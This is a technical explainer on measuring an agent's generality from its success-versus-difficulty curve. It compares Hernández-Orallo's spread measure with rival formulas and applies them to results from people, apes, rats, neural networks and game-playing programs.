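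An agent with uneven knowledge shows why this is a reasonable measure of generality. Suppose it solves everything up to difficulty 8 in vocabulary, 6 in arithmetic, 4 in map reading and 2 in music, and nothing harder. If the test has equal numbers of items from each subject at every difficulty, the agent's capability is the average of the four levels, 5, and its spread is their standard deviation, 2.24. The evaluator can compute both values from the curve alone, without knowing how many subjects there are or which items belong to each.

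Hernández-Orallo proves the result in *I.G* for the case where the curve follows a normal distribution:

ψ(h) = 1 − Φ((h − μ) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is the difficulty at which the agent succeeds half the time, and σ sets how gradually its success declines. If μ is several times larger than σ, then M = (μ² + σ²) / 2, and so S = σ. The curve's steepest slope is −1/(σ√(2π)), about −0.4 times the generality, so a steeper fall means a more general agent.

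The same reading applies to item response theory. In its simplest version, all items share the same discrimination, a, and an agent's ability only shifts its predicted curve. For every agent whose ability is well above zero on the scale, the curve has a spread of about 1.8/a. A researcher who used these predicted curves instead of the observed results would therefore find all such agents equally general.

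A gradual decline can also occur because a person's ability varies during the test, rather than because they are a specialist. Hernández-Orallo notes that psychometrics already had a measure equal to 1/σ, called person reliability, which Lumsden introduced to capture this variation. Someone who is equally good at all subjects but whose concentration comes and goes may have the same curve as a specialist. Repeating the test would tell them apart, because the specialist would fail mostly the same items again, while the distracted person would fail different ones.

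The 70 per cent threshold described earlier for counting an item as solved removes this kind of variation. Suppose an agent's chance of success depends only on difficulty and follows a normal curve with μ = 10 and σ = 2. The spread computed from its average results is 2. With the threshold, the agent passes every item up to difficulty 8.95 and none beyond, so the spread is zero.

### The eight properties

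The 2021 paper lists eight properties of the measures. The first, translation, means that an agent can become more capable without becoming less general. If the agent's curve moves right by k units of difficulty, with complete success on the k units added at the easy end, its capability rises by k. Hernández-Orallo proves that its generality stays the same, because M grows by kΨ + k²/2 and these extra terms cancel out in 2M − Ψ². He plots two curves of the same shape about four units apart, with capabilities of 10.50 and 14.51 and a spread of 0.25 for both.

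Compactness means that generality rises when success moves from harder items to easier ones while capability stays the same. If the coin-tosser instead fails every item in the hardest bin and solves every item in the easiest, its success rates become 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and its spread falls from 2.5 to 1.5. If difficulty reflects the resources a task requires, the agent now achieves the same capability with fewer resources. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use this to explain why evolution or engineers under pressure to save resources might favour generality.

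The next three properties give the spread of particular curves:

- **Maximum generality.** If an agent succeeds at everything up to Ψ and at nothing beyond, no success can move further left. Spread is zero and generality is infinite.
- **Constant interval.** If an agent has the same success rate c from difficulty 0 to q, then Ψ = cq and S = √(Ψ(q − Ψ)).
- **Minimum generality.** For a given capability on a scale that ends at q, the least general agent fails everything up to q − Ψ and solves everything from there to q. Its spread is √(2Ψ(q − Ψ)).

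For a capability of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, the largest possible spread is 3.54, so the inverted agent's spread is close to the maximum.

Task transitivity means that a completely general agent that solves a task also solves every easier task. Agent transitivity means that, of two completely general agents, the more capable one solves everything the other solves. The psychologist Louis Guttman described this kind of pattern in the 1940s. Hernández-Orallo illustrates it with arithmetic, where people who can multiply can normally also add. He notes exceptions even there, such as multiplying by zero or one, which requires no addition.

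Real agents are not completely general, so neither kind of transitivity is guaranteed, even when one agent has the higher success rate at every difficulty. If one agent solves 60 per cent of the items at some level and another solves 40 per cent, the second may still solve items that the first fails. In a general video-game competition that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cite, different programs did best on different games.

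A high but finite generality still allows a weaker prediction. If success never rises with difficulty, Cantelli's inequality, a standard result about means and standard deviations, implies that the agent's success rate is at least k²/(1 + k²) at a difficulty k spreads below its capability. An agent with a capability of 10 and a spread of 1 must solve at least 90 per cent of the items at difficulty 7. With a spread of 5, the guarantee at the same difficulty is only 26 per cent. These are worst cases, and most agents would do better.

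Finally, capability and spread have the same unit as difficulty. Generality is therefore measured per unit of difficulty, which makes it awkward to compare between tests. If an evaluator counts smells in tens instead of ones, every rat's spread becomes ten times smaller and its generality ten times larger.

### Normalised generality

The iris-flower experiment described earlier shows why Γ is hard to compare across scales. When difficulty was the share of similar flowers from other species, the most capable classifier was a neural network with a spread of 0.194 and a generality of 5.2. When difficulty was the number of conditions in a decision tree, the most capable classifier had a spread of 0.379 and a generality of 2.6. Calling the neural network twice as general would be meaningless because the two scales have different units.

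Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore compare an agent's spread with the spreads possible for agents of the same capability on the same scale. On a scale that ends at q, the squared spread ranges from zero for a perfect drop to 2Ψ(q − Ψ) for the least general agent. A constant success rate gives Ψ(q − Ψ), halfway between the two. Normalised generality, γ, is meant to be +1 for the perfect drop, 0 for the constant rate and −1 for the least general agent.

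The paper defines it in two steps:

s = √((S² − S²const) / (S²max − S²const))

γ = −s

As printed, the formula breaks down for any agent that is more general than the constant case. For the generalist, the fraction is (0.25 − 6.25) / (12.5 − 6.25) = −0.96, which has no real square root. One way to repair the formula is to drop the root. Since S²max is twice S²const, this simplifies to

γ = 1 − S² / (Ψ(q − Ψ))

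The other repair is a signed root, which takes the square root of the fraction's absolute value and then restores the sign. Both repairs give similar values for the three agents. Without the root, γ is 0.96 for the generalist, 0 for the coin-tosser and −0.96 for the inverted agent. With the signed root, the values are 0.98, 0 and −0.98.

Both versions rank agents of any capability in the same order, but their values can differ a lot in the middle of the range. An agent whose squared spread is three quarters of the constant agent's has a γ of 0.25 without the root and 0.5 with it. The paper's main text reports averages, such as 0.31 for people solving mazes, without stating which version produced them. For a single person, a γ of 0.31 would mean a squared spread 31 per cent below the constant case without the root, but only about 10 per cent below it with the root. It is therefore safest to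 use the published values only to judge which agents are more general than others and whether they do better than the constant case, not by how much.

A negative γ shows that the agent does better on some harder items than on some easier ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call such agents "abstruse". A curve that never rises can't have a negative γ, because a quantity that lies between 0 and q and has a mean of Ψ has a variance of at most Ψ(q − Ψ). The curve can still rise in places when γ is positive.

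γ can become positive just because the test gets longer. Suppose the evaluator adds items with difficulties from 5 to 10, and all three agents fail all of them. Their capability, spread and Γ stay the same. But without the root, the coin-tosser's γ rises from 0 to 0.67, and the inverted agent's rises from −0.96 to 0.35, even though it still fails every item below difficulty 2. Adding very easy items that an agent solves also raises γ. Since γ depends on the length of the scale, though not on its unit, comparisons are safest between agents tested on the same range of difficulties.

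### How the results can go wrong

In the earlier example of a test that ends too early, the agent's success declines steadily from complete at difficulty 4 to zero at 12. If the hardest item has a difficulty of 6, the agent's spread appears to be 0.52 instead of 2.3, and its generality appears to be 1.9 instead of 0.43. Its normalised generality, calculated without the root, hardly changes, falling from 0.83 to 0.81. But for an agent whose success declines steadily between difficulties 0 and 12, ending the test at 6 lowers normalised generality (γ) from 0.67 to 0.44 and raises generality (Γ) from 0.29 to 0.52.

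This was a concern in the experiment where people, macaques and neural networks recognised distorted pictures, because the items covered only a small range of difficulty. Capability and normalised generality had a correlation of 0.92, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concede that the experiment's setup alone might explain this.

An agent with a 50 per cent chance of getting each item right can look perfectly general if there are too few items per difficulty bin. If it answers one item at each of five difficulties, there are 32 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. In six of them, including all right and all wrong, the agent never succeeds on a harder item than one it failed, so the measured spread is zero. It therefore has a 19 per cent chance of an infinite generality score. With two items per bin, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent. The paper gives five items as the rough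 minimum for this analysis, which is enough to run the calculation but too few to trust the result for a single agent.

Small samples also bias the spread downwards. The estimate of M is right on average, but the formula subtracts the square of the estimated capability, which is too large on average because the estimate is noisy. The coin-tosser's squared spread averages 5 with one item per bin and 6.2 with 25 items per bin, while the true value is 6.25.

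Lucky guesses make an agent look more capable and less general than it is. Suppose an agent solves everything up to difficulty 5 and guesses between two answers beyond that. Without guessing, it would have a capability of 5 and a spread of zero. If the test ends at difficulty 10, the agent's capability appears to be 7.5 and its spread 2.5. If the test ends at 20, its capability appears to be 12.5 and its spread 7.5. Setting a maximum difficulty keeps the area finite, but it doesn't remove this error.

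The standard correction for guessing in test design replaces each success rate ψ with (ψ − c) / (1 − c), where c is the success rate from guessing alone. For the agent above, this changes a success rate of 0.5 to 0 and restores the perfect drop. The correction assumes that agents guess at random when they don't know the answer. An agent that consistently chooses a tempting wrong answer will score below the guessing rate, so its corrected success rate will be negative.

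Finally, an agent with a perfect drop has infinite generality, so one such agent makes the average generality of its group infinite. Generality alone also can't distinguish between perfect agents, so one has to report capability as well. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, whose earlier formula has the same drawback, give the example of one agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 and another that is perfect up to 2. The 2021 paper plots each agent's capability against its spread, which puts perfect agents at zero spread instead of at infinity.

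Software may give a perfect agent a large finite generality, because joining the points of the curve with straight lines turns even a perfect drop into a slope between the last success and the first failure. If those points are d apart, the spread is d/√12. In *I.G*, Hernández-Orallo plots two "maximally general agents" with capabilities of 5 and 10, and the generality printed for both is 17.32. Points 0.2 apart would give this value, so it reflects the spacing of the points rather than a difference between these agents and perfect ones. (A program that applies the trapezoidal rule separately to ψ and to h · ψ can even produce a negative squared spread for a perfect drop.) With real items, d is the gap between the hardest bin the agent passes and the easiest one it fails, and a test cannot measure a spread much smaller than this gap.

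## Choosing between rival formulas for generality

Spread is one of several ways to measure generality from an agent characteristic curve. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo published a different formula in 2018, psychologists began measuring how steeply an individual's curve falls in the 1940s, and Dhar and colleagues give another formula. Which of two agents counts as more general can depend on the measure used.

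### Variance within each level of difficulty

The 2018 measure sorts the items into levels of difficulty and takes the variance of the agent's results at each level. Generality is one divided by the sum of these variances:

G = 1 / Σ σ²(h)

The reasoning is that a general agent does equally well on items of equal difficulty, so any variance in its results at one difficulty level must come from something else. For pass-or-fail results with a success rate of ψ, the variance is ψ(1 − ψ). It is zero if the agent solves all or none of the items at that level, and peaks at 0.25 if it solves half.

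The generalist from the last section, with success rates of 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 in five bins, gets a G of 4, and the coin-tosser gets 0.8. The 2021 measure ranks them the same way, at 2 and 0.4. But the inverted agent, with rates of 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, also gets a G of 4, while the 2021 measure gives it only 0.29. An agent that solves only the hardest items can even have an infinite G, just like one that solves only the easiest, because the formula adds up the levels without regard to their order. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe their measure as showing whether an agent is consistently good at easy problems and bad at difficult ones, but it measures only the consistency.

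G also depends on the number of difficulty bins. Splitting each of the generalist's bins in two, with the same success rates, doubles the sum and halves G. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo mention that an integral could replace the sum when difficulty is continuous. In practice, this means multiplying each variance by the width of its bin, so that splitting bins this way no longer changes G.

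With that change, the two measures are closely related for any curve that falls steadily from 1 to 0. Spread is the standard deviation of X, the difficulty at which the agent starts to fail in a randomly chosen subject. The integral of ψ(1 − ψ) is half the average gap between two independent draws of X. For a logistic curve with slope a, spread is about 1.8/a and the integral is about 1/a, so both measures rank such agents identically. The measures disagree seriously when success rises with difficulty.

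### Noise and specialisation

The 2021 measure doesn't distinguish a guesser from a specialist, because it uses only the average success at each difficulty. An agent that passes half of the items at every difficulty gets a spread of 2.5 whether it guesses or specializes in half of the subjects. The 2018 measure doesn't distinguish them either if the agent attempts each item only once, because the variance of pass-or-fail results depends only on their average.

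In his 1977 work on person reliability, Lumsden attributed shallow curves entirely to noise. According to *The Person Response Curve* (Trabin and Weiss, 1979), he distinguished long-term trends in a person's ability, short-term swells due to mood, and moment-to-moment tremors. Only the tremors matter within a single test. A person solves an item whenever their ability at that moment exceeds its difficulty. Someone with average ability 5 and tremors with a standard deviation of 1 would solve 84 per cent of items of difficulty 4 and 16 per cent of those of difficulty 6.

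Repeated trials show how much of an agent's inconsistency is noise and how much is specialisation. Let pᵢ be the agent's chance of solving item i, and ψ the average of these chances at one level of difficulty. Then

ψ(1 − ψ) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) measures noise, or how unpredictable the result is on each item. The variance of pᵢ measures specialisation, or how much the agent's chances differ between equally difficult items. At each level, the guesser's 0.25 is all noise, while the specialist's is all specialisation. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on half of the items and 30 per cent on the other half has a total of 0.24, of which 0.15 is noise and 0.09 is specialisation.

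The evaluator has to estimate each pᵢ from a limited number of attempts. After one attempt per item, the observed success rates of the guesser and the specialist both have a variance of about 0.25. After ten attempts per item, the guesser's variance falls to about 0.025 and the specialist's stays at 0.25. Even two attempts per item help distinguish them if there are many items, because the specialist gets the same result both times on every item and the guesser does so on only about half.

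Once the success rates are known, the 2018 measure distinguishes these agents but exaggerates the difference. The specialist's G stays at 0.8, while the guesser's becomes infinite because it is equally unreliable on every item. The 2021 measure still gives both agents the same value unless the evaluator applies the 70 per cent threshold described earlier. With that threshold, the guesser passes no items and has a capability of zero, while the specialist's results don't change.

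Repeated trials are less straightforward with language models. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that a model may give different answers to the same prompt, and that a spelling error or a synonym can also change its answer. If the evaluator sets the model to always choose its most probable answer, its guesses will repeat exactly and look like specialisation. Rewording the question between attempts reduces this risk.

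Leaked test items can also make an agent look specialised, because it may succeed on hard items it has memorised and fail easier ones. Zhuang and colleagues suggest flagging any test-taker with this pattern, since it may have guessed the hard items or seen them before. Repeating the test exposes guesses but not memorised answers, which stay correct every time.

### The slope of a fitted curve

Another approach is to fit a logistic curve to each agent's results:

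ψ(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(h − θ)))

Here θ is the difficulty at which the agent succeeds half the time, and α sets how steeply its success falls. A higher α means a more general agent. For their analysis of video games, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo use a simpler version, the slope of the unfitted curve where it crosses a success rate of 0.5.

Standard item response models cannot provide α because they assign slopes to items and give each agent only an ability. The psychometrician Benjamin Wright defended this restriction on principle. If agents have different slopes, their curves cross, and which agent is better depends on the item. For example, an agent with θ = 5 and α = 2 solves 98 per cent of items of difficulty 3 and 2 per cent of items of difficulty 7, while an agent with θ = 4.5 and α = 0.5 solves 68 and 22 per cent. According to Trabin and Weiss, Wright thought that studying such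 variation would "wreak havoc with the logic and practice of measurement". That worry is reasonable when the aim is to rank students on one scale, but a measure of generality has to allow curves to cross because specialists beat generalists on some hard items.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo also argue that pass-or-fail answers leave no extra degree of freedom for an agent's slope. This is true of the variance of all the agent's results taken together, but its successes can still be distributed across difficulty in different ways. *Person Fit and Person Reliability* (Bell, 1982) reported slopes for 319 Australian secondary-school students, each calculated from right or wrong answers to 40 verbal items.

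Slopes are harder to measure reliably than abilities. In 1941, Charles Mosier estimated both from test data and compared the estimates from odd-numbered and even-numbered items. The reliability was 0.88 for ability but only 0.55 for the person's variability, which corresponds to the spread of the curve. Trabin and Weiss suspect this low figure is why nobody pursued the subject for the next 30 years.

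In their own study, Trabin and Weiss tested 151 psychology students on 216 vocabulary questions, sorted into nine levels of difficulty. They predicted each student's curve from a standard model in which people differ only in ability. The predictions were good for over 90 per cent of the students, so individual slopes would have added little. However, a vocabulary test covers one subject, so it leaves little room for the specialisation that a broad test could reveal.

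A slope also doesn't measure success at the ends of the curve. Trabin and Weiss draw curves for three imaginary people with the same total score. One person's success rate falls steeply from 100 per cent to zero. The other two miss about a fifth of the easiest items and solve some of the hardest, which might indicate carelessness, guessing or a second ability that the test draws on. Suppose one agent solves every item up to difficulty 2, then its success rate falls steadily to zero at 3. Another agent solves 80 per cent of items up to 2.2, then its success rate falls at the same pace to 20 per cent at 2.8 and stays there until the scale ends at 5. Both have a capability of 2.5 and the same slope at the midpoint, but their spreads are 0.29 and 1.59.

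The adaptive tests that Zhuang and colleagues recommend for AI would make these ends harder to see. Such a test estimates the model's ability as it runs and mostly chooses items close to that level. Zhuang and colleagues cite a study in which 50 items from a benchmark of nearly 1,000 ranked AI systems in almost the same order as the full benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Adaptive testing is efficient for ranking, but it skips most of the easy items that a specialist might fail.

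### Guttman patterns and person fit

Psychologists call a perfect drop in success a Guttman pattern. In *I.G*, Hernández-Orallo identifies the norm conformity index as one of the older measures closest to generality. It essentially counts how often an agent breaks this pattern by failing an easier item and solving a harder one. Its connection with the 2021 measure is exact in one case, when the items are one unit of difficulty apart and each has its own bin. The squared spread is then twice the number of these misordered pairs.

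Person-fit statistics have a different purpose, which is to help examiners look for cheating, carelessness or language problems. They measure how surprising someone's answers are under an item response model. A common one, outfit, gives more unexpected answers higher values, then averages the values across all answers. In the simplest model, failing an item 3 units below one's ability has a value of e³, or about 20, while solving it has a value of about 0.05. The expected average under the model is 1.

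Winsteps' help page *Dichotomous mean-square fit statistics* gives the outfit of several patterns of answers to 16 items. The table compares outfit with the other measures. The agent solves eight items in every pattern, so its average score is always 0.5. Normalised generality (γ) is the version without the root, and the 2018 measure groups the items in fours.

| Pattern | Results, easiest to hardest | Misordered pairs | γ (2021) | G (2018) | Outfit |
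|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect drop | 1111111100000000 | 0 | 1 | ∞ | 0.3 |
| Typical under the model | 1110110110100000 | 9 | 0.72 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Careless slip | 0111111110000000 | 8 | 0.75 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Lucky guess | 1111111000000001 | 8 | 0.75 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Special knowledge | 1111000011110000 | 16 | 0.50 | ∞ | 0.9 |
| Alternating answers | 1010101010101010 | 28 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Reversed | 0000000011111111 | 64 | −1 | ∞ | 12.6 |

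Outfit is a poor measure of generality. An agent that passes every item up to some difficulty and fails every harder one scores 0.3, which psychometricians call overfit because its answers follow difficulty more closely than the model predicts. If that agent also fails the easiest item, its outfit rises to 3.8, while an agent that fails a whole block of items easier than the ones it passes scores a normal 0.9. The 2021 measure rates the agent with the single slip as more general than the one with the block of failures.

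The 2018 measure also depends heavily on how the items are grouped. G is infinite here only because that block of failures exactly fills one group of four. Shifting the group boundaries by two items reduces G to 1.3.

Outfit and the slope often agree on ordinary test results, where extreme patterns are rare. Bell found a correlation of −0.84 between the slope of a student's curve and a closely related misfit index. He derived the slopes from the correlation between each student's answers and the items' difficulties. That correlation cannot replace spread either, because it varies with where the agent starts to fail. With evenly spaced items, an agent that passes every item in the easier half and fails the rest has a correlation of −0.87. An agent that passes only the easiest tenth has a correlation of −0.52, although both agents are perfectly general.

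### The formula in *On the Measure of a Model*

Dhar and colleagues define spread as

S² = ∫₀^∞ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the agent's successes, and generality is again 1/S. For a perfect drop at difficulty a, h̄ is a/2 and S² is a³/12. An agent that solves everything up to 2 therefore has a generality of 1.22, and one that solves everything up to 8 has a generality of 0.15. Both should have a spread of zero.

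The formula also gives high scores to narrow specialists. An agent that solves only the items between difficulties 9 and 10 gets a generality of 3.46, while one that solves everything up to 10 gets 0.11. Any narrow cluster of successes gives a small spread, wherever it lies on the difficulty scale. This contradicts Dhar and colleagues' claim that a small spread means success on the easier part of the scale followed by a clean decline.

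For a falling curve, ψ(h) is the probability that the agent still succeeds at difficulty h, so the difficulty at which it starts to fail has the distribution −ψ′(h), the rate at which the curve falls. The original formula mistakenly uses ψ(h) as that distribution. Replacing ψ(h) with −ψ′(h), and h̄ with capability, gives the 2021 spread for any curve that falls from 1 to 0. Dividing the original formula by capability would not be enough, because a perfect drop would still have a squared spread of a²/12.

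The same paper also defines generality as a model's average performance across tasks, which is yet another quantity. A published generality value therefore means little without the formula used to calculate it.

### Which formula suits which data

The 2021 measure is the best choice for pass-or-fail results from one attempt per item, provided that distances on the difficulty scale are meaningful. It doesn't require a fitted model, and it penalises agents that solve hard items while failing easier ones. If the agent attempts each item several times, the evaluator should also split the variance at each difficulty level into noise and specialisation. Graded scores should be split this way too, but only if repeated attempts show how much each item's score varies by chance.

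If the difficulties are only a ranking, a better measure is the number of misordered pairs divided by the largest possible number, the number of items solved times the number failed. The special-knowledge pattern in the table would get 16/64, or 0.25. A logistic curve with its own slope for each agent is useful when results are sparse and success seems to decline smoothly, but the evaluator should check the easiest and hardest items separately. Person-fit statistics are best kept for finding individual answers that need an explanation, such as a leaked question or an error in the answer key.

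## Comparing humans, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the 2021 measure to eleven sets of results from people, apes, monkeys, rats and computer programs. They gave the maze test themselves and took most of the other results from earlier studies. The machines include chess programs from 2005, image-recognition networks from 2018 or earlier and small programs for solving letter series. All of them predate today's AI models, so their scores don't show how general AI is now. The comparisons are useful mainly for seeing how the measure behaves on real data.

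Most of the results are averages of normalised generality, γ. γ is negative exactly when the average difficulty of an agent's successes, M/Ψ, is above the midpoint of the scale, q/2. This is because γ is negative when the squared spread, 2M − Ψ², is greater than Ψ(q − Ψ), which simplifies to M/Ψ > q/2.

### People solving mazes

Only people took the maze test. They tried 23 of Elithorn's mazes, whose difficulty values ran from 8.88 to 19.41. In notes published with the data, Hernandez-Orallo lists 530 participants. The analysis covers the 496 who gave details such as age and education.

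The people's average γ was 0.31, and 66 of them, or 13 per cent, had a negative value. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that these 66 may have used strategies that suit some mazes and not others, such as keeping to the middle of the lattice. Chance could also produce many of the negative values. Suppose the 23 mazes are evenly spaced in difficulty, and someone's true success rate falls steadily from 80 per cent on the easiest to 40 per cent on the hardest. They would still get a negative γ on about one test in ten, through bad luck on easy mazes and good luck on hard ones. Testing the same people on a second set of mazes would show whether the same ones got negative values again.

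Differences between groups of people were small. Men had a slightly higher average generality than women (0.32 against 0.29) but also a slightly higher share of negative values (14.3 per cent against 11.8), a gap that chance could easily produce. Education made almost no difference, and younger people were usually more general.

The researchers also ran a factor analysis, the older way of looking for generality. No single factor explained more than 12.3 per cent of the variance, so they found no sign of a dominant general factor in the maze results. (The low figure is unsurprising, because single right-or-wrong items correlate more weakly than whole tests do.) Yet some individuals had very high generality, which factor analysis cannot detect.

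### People against programs

The C-test put people and programs on the same scale, with Levin's Kt as the measure of difficulty. Its items came from a set of 20 letter series to continue and 15 with a gap to fill. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reused the results of 48 people and added those of 12 programs.

Two of the programs, repdiff and alternate, look for arithmetic progressions in the alphabet. They reached capabilities between 11 and 12 but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series built on progressions but missed simple ones built on other patterns. This is the paper's clearest case of high capability with limited generality, which the average score would not show.

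MagicHaskeller, a system that writes short programs to fit examples, scored near the middle of the human group on both capability and generality, although it was not designed for letter series. Six programs that each gave the same letter every time ranked at the bottom. How often a given letter is the right answer has little to do with the difficulty of the series, so most of these programs came out near the constant case. The exception was the program that always answered "a", because a few easy series had that answer.

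The average γ was 0.45 for the 48 people and 0.41 for all 60 participants, which implies an average of about 0.25 for the programs. That gap is weak evidence about machines in general, because the researchers chose the programs, and half of them gave the same answer every time. The human figure is more informative, because the Kt scale does not depend on human results.

A second comparison between people and a program had the opposite result. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) tested 20 staff and doctoral students from a university department against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward in each situation. The player moved around a network of three to nine cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, followed a repeating pattern of moves and left rewards in the cells they visited, positive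 for Good and negative for Evil. The player did not know at first which character was which.

Each person did seven exercises, and Q-learning did seven in each of its 20 runs, so people and Q-learning each completed 140. Rewards could range from −1 to 1, and a player moving at random would average zero. Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers estimated the complexity of each exercise by compressing the characters' pattern of moves and measuring the length of the result. Rewards fell as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.444 for Q-learning and −0.257 for people.

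In the success curves that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues drew for these exercises, humans and Q-learning had similar capability, but Q-learning was more general. This fits the correlations, because a closer link between success and difficulty usually means a smaller spread.

Several features of the experiment favoured Q-learning. The researchers had tuned it by trying 400 combinations of two settings on environments of this type. It also started each exercise from scratch, while people carried over whatever they had learned or wrongly assumed. Separately, the complexity estimate was crude because the patterns averaged only about three to nine moves, which is too short for a compression program to measure well.

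There is also a statistical problem. The comparison used one curve for all the people and another for all the runs of Q-learning. Pooling agents in this way adds the differences between them to the spread:

S² of the pooled curve = average S² of the individuals + variance of their Ψ

Pooling results across a group can make its members look less general than they are. If half of the group solves everything up to difficulty 4 and the other half everything up to 8, each member has a spread of zero, but the pooled curve has a spread of 2. Twenty people probably vary more in capability than 20 runs of one algorithm, so pooling would make the people look less general even if each were as general as the algorithm.

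Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not regard Q-learning as very intelligent and concluded that their test was probably not general enough to reflect the real difference between Q-learning and humans. The same doubt applies to the generality result, which describes how Q-learning's success falls off within one narrow family of exercises. An algorithm can show a clean decline there and still be useless at everything else.

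### Primates and neural networks

The picture-recognition experiment is the only one in which people, another species and machines all did the same task. In *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans* (2018), Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues investigated whether neural networks could predict how primates perform on each image. They collected results from 1,472 anonymous people, five macaques and several image-recognition networks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues included six of the networks in their analysis.

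People had the highest capability and generality. A version of Google's GoogLeNet came second on both, ahead of the macaques. But on items with a difficulty of 2 or less, people and macaques always had a success rate above 0.6, while every network fell below that level somewhere in that range. A measure of generality should detect failures on the easiest items. If these rates are plain proportions of right answers, though, 0.6 is only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing between two pictures.

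McGovern Institute's *Testing the limits of artificial visual recognition systems* (2018) reports that the networks still fell short of the primates on individual images after further training on images that looked more like those in the test, an advantage that the people and monkeys did not have. This suggests that the networks did not fail only because the test images were artificial and unfamiliar.

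Pooling also makes the human group's lead more convincing. The analysis treats 1,472 people as one agent, so differences between them add to the spread, whereas each network has its own curve. People came first despite this added spread. The low placing of the five macaques is less certain, because it may partly reflect differences between the animals.

The narrow range of difficulty is a more serious weakness. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain that an agent with high capability on this test would usually have a curve that ends in a steep fall, which raises its generality. The test's design may therefore account for the 0.92 correlation between capability and γ, and for part of the human lead in generality. Testing with harder images would show whether people's success really falls more sharply than the networks' does.

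### Rats and the idea of a memory span

In the odour span task, the number of smells a rat has to remember grows as the session goes on. Researchers often summarise the result as a span, which is the number of correct responses in a row from the start of the session, minus one. This treats memory as having a fixed capacity, so the rat should be right until it reaches that capacity and unreliable afterwards.

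A memory span can be misleading if accuracy doesn't fall as the number of items to remember grows. A rat that was right 90 per cent of the time, however many smells it had met, would on average make its first mistake after nine correct responses. This would give it a span of about 8, although it would do just as well with 70 smells.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reanalysed the results of ten rats in sessions of 36, 48 and 72 smells. The average γ was 0.28, and most of the rats were close to the constant case. Their success declined slightly both before and after the limit that their capability would suggest. The researchers concluded that this casts doubt on the idea of a fixed capacity, at least for this task.

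The curves support that conclusion better than the γ value does. On a scale that ends at 72, a rat that remembered exactly 12 smells and then guessed between two options would have a γ of 0.29 (without the root), almost the same as the observed average. But its success rate would fall to 50 per cent after the twelfth smell and stay there, whereas the real rats' success rate declined only slightly across the range.

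Results at the hard end of the scale are less reliable for two reasons. Only the longest sessions included more than 48 smells, so the last few points are based on fewer trials. The number of smells also rises during a session, so a decline could come from tiredness or loss of interest as well as from memory load.

### Apes, and the effect of ranking

Tests for animals seldom come with a difficulty scale. Hernández-Orallo observes in *I.G* that researchers include items of varying difficulty but do not usually analyse that difficulty systematically, for example by working out the demands of each item. He and his colleagues therefore used ranks to score 53 orangutans on five tasks about the physical world, counting an item as passed if an ape did better than a certain share of the group. The average γ was 0.74.

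The observed 0.74 is hardly any evidence that individual orangutans are general, because ranking produces much of it automatically. Ninety per cent of the apes must beat the bottom tenth, half must beat the median, and so on. If there are no ties, the group's pooled curve is a straight line from 1 down to 0, whatever the apes are like. Such a line has a γ of 0.67 without the root and 0.82 with the signed root. Individual apes will average roughly 0.67 or more without the root, because pooling can only add to the spread. If every orangutan were given a random rank on each of the five tasks, the average would still be about 0.7.

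The Primate Cognition Test Battery compares young human children, chimpanzees and orangutans on physical and social tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues took difficulty from a fixed reference distribution of results and found an average γ of 0.91, the highest in the paper. If the reference group resembles the agents under test, this method makes success fall as difficulty rises, much as using ranks does, but 0.91 is far enough above 0.67 to suggest some real consistency across the tasks. The average combines all three species, so it is not evidence that children are more general than apes.

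A more recent experiment gives another reason for caution about species averages. Discover Wildlife's *Researchers tested the cognitive ability of apes* reports that a team at Leuphana University of Lüneburg followed 48 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans for 18 months. According to Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence*, each ape had its own stable strengths and weaknesses. Performance depended on the animal's social group, sex, upbringing and earlier experience of research. An ape that did well on one social task was no more likely than the others to do well on another.

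These findings support measuring generality for each animal, as the 2021 paper proposes, but they also show that using ranks to do so can mislead. Even on a test of several unrelated tasks, ranking would give the apes an average γ of about 0.67 or more. A better test would vary the difficulty within each task directly, for instance by making an ape wait longer before it searches for hidden food.

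### Machines playing video games

Two collections of video games were used to compare machines. One is a set of Atari games from the late 1970s and 1980s. The other comes from the General Video Game AI competition, which tests programs on previously unseen games.

In the 2021 analysis, 23 AI systems played 45 Atari games, and a human player's scores served as the reference. The average γ was 0.88 when success meant matching the human and 0.83 with ranks. Another 23 systems played 49 games from the competition, and their average γ was 0.78 with ranks. The ranked values have the same built-in baseline as the orangutans' values. The value based on the human reference has it too, because a game's difficulty is then the share of systems that fail it, so the average success rate must fall as difficulty rises. On this evidence, the systems tended to succeed at the same Atari games, but it is hard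 to say how general any of them was.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) asked whether the best game players had become good by specialising. For Atari, they gathered results from about a dozen papers for about 40 techniques, many of them variants of DQN, a deep-learning method that learns from the screen and the score. They excluded programs that could look ahead by simulating the game, since human players can't do that. For the competition, they used the 23 entries from 2015, which had played five levels of each of the 49 games, five times per level, for 28,175 attempts in all.

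They compared two possible indicators of specialisation. Regularity is one divided by the variance of all an agent's results, regardless of difficulty. Generality takes difficulty into account, and they approximated it by the slope of the agent's curve.

| Correlation of ability with | Atari games | Competition games |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | −0.68 | −0.84 |
| Generality | −0.16 | −0.03 |

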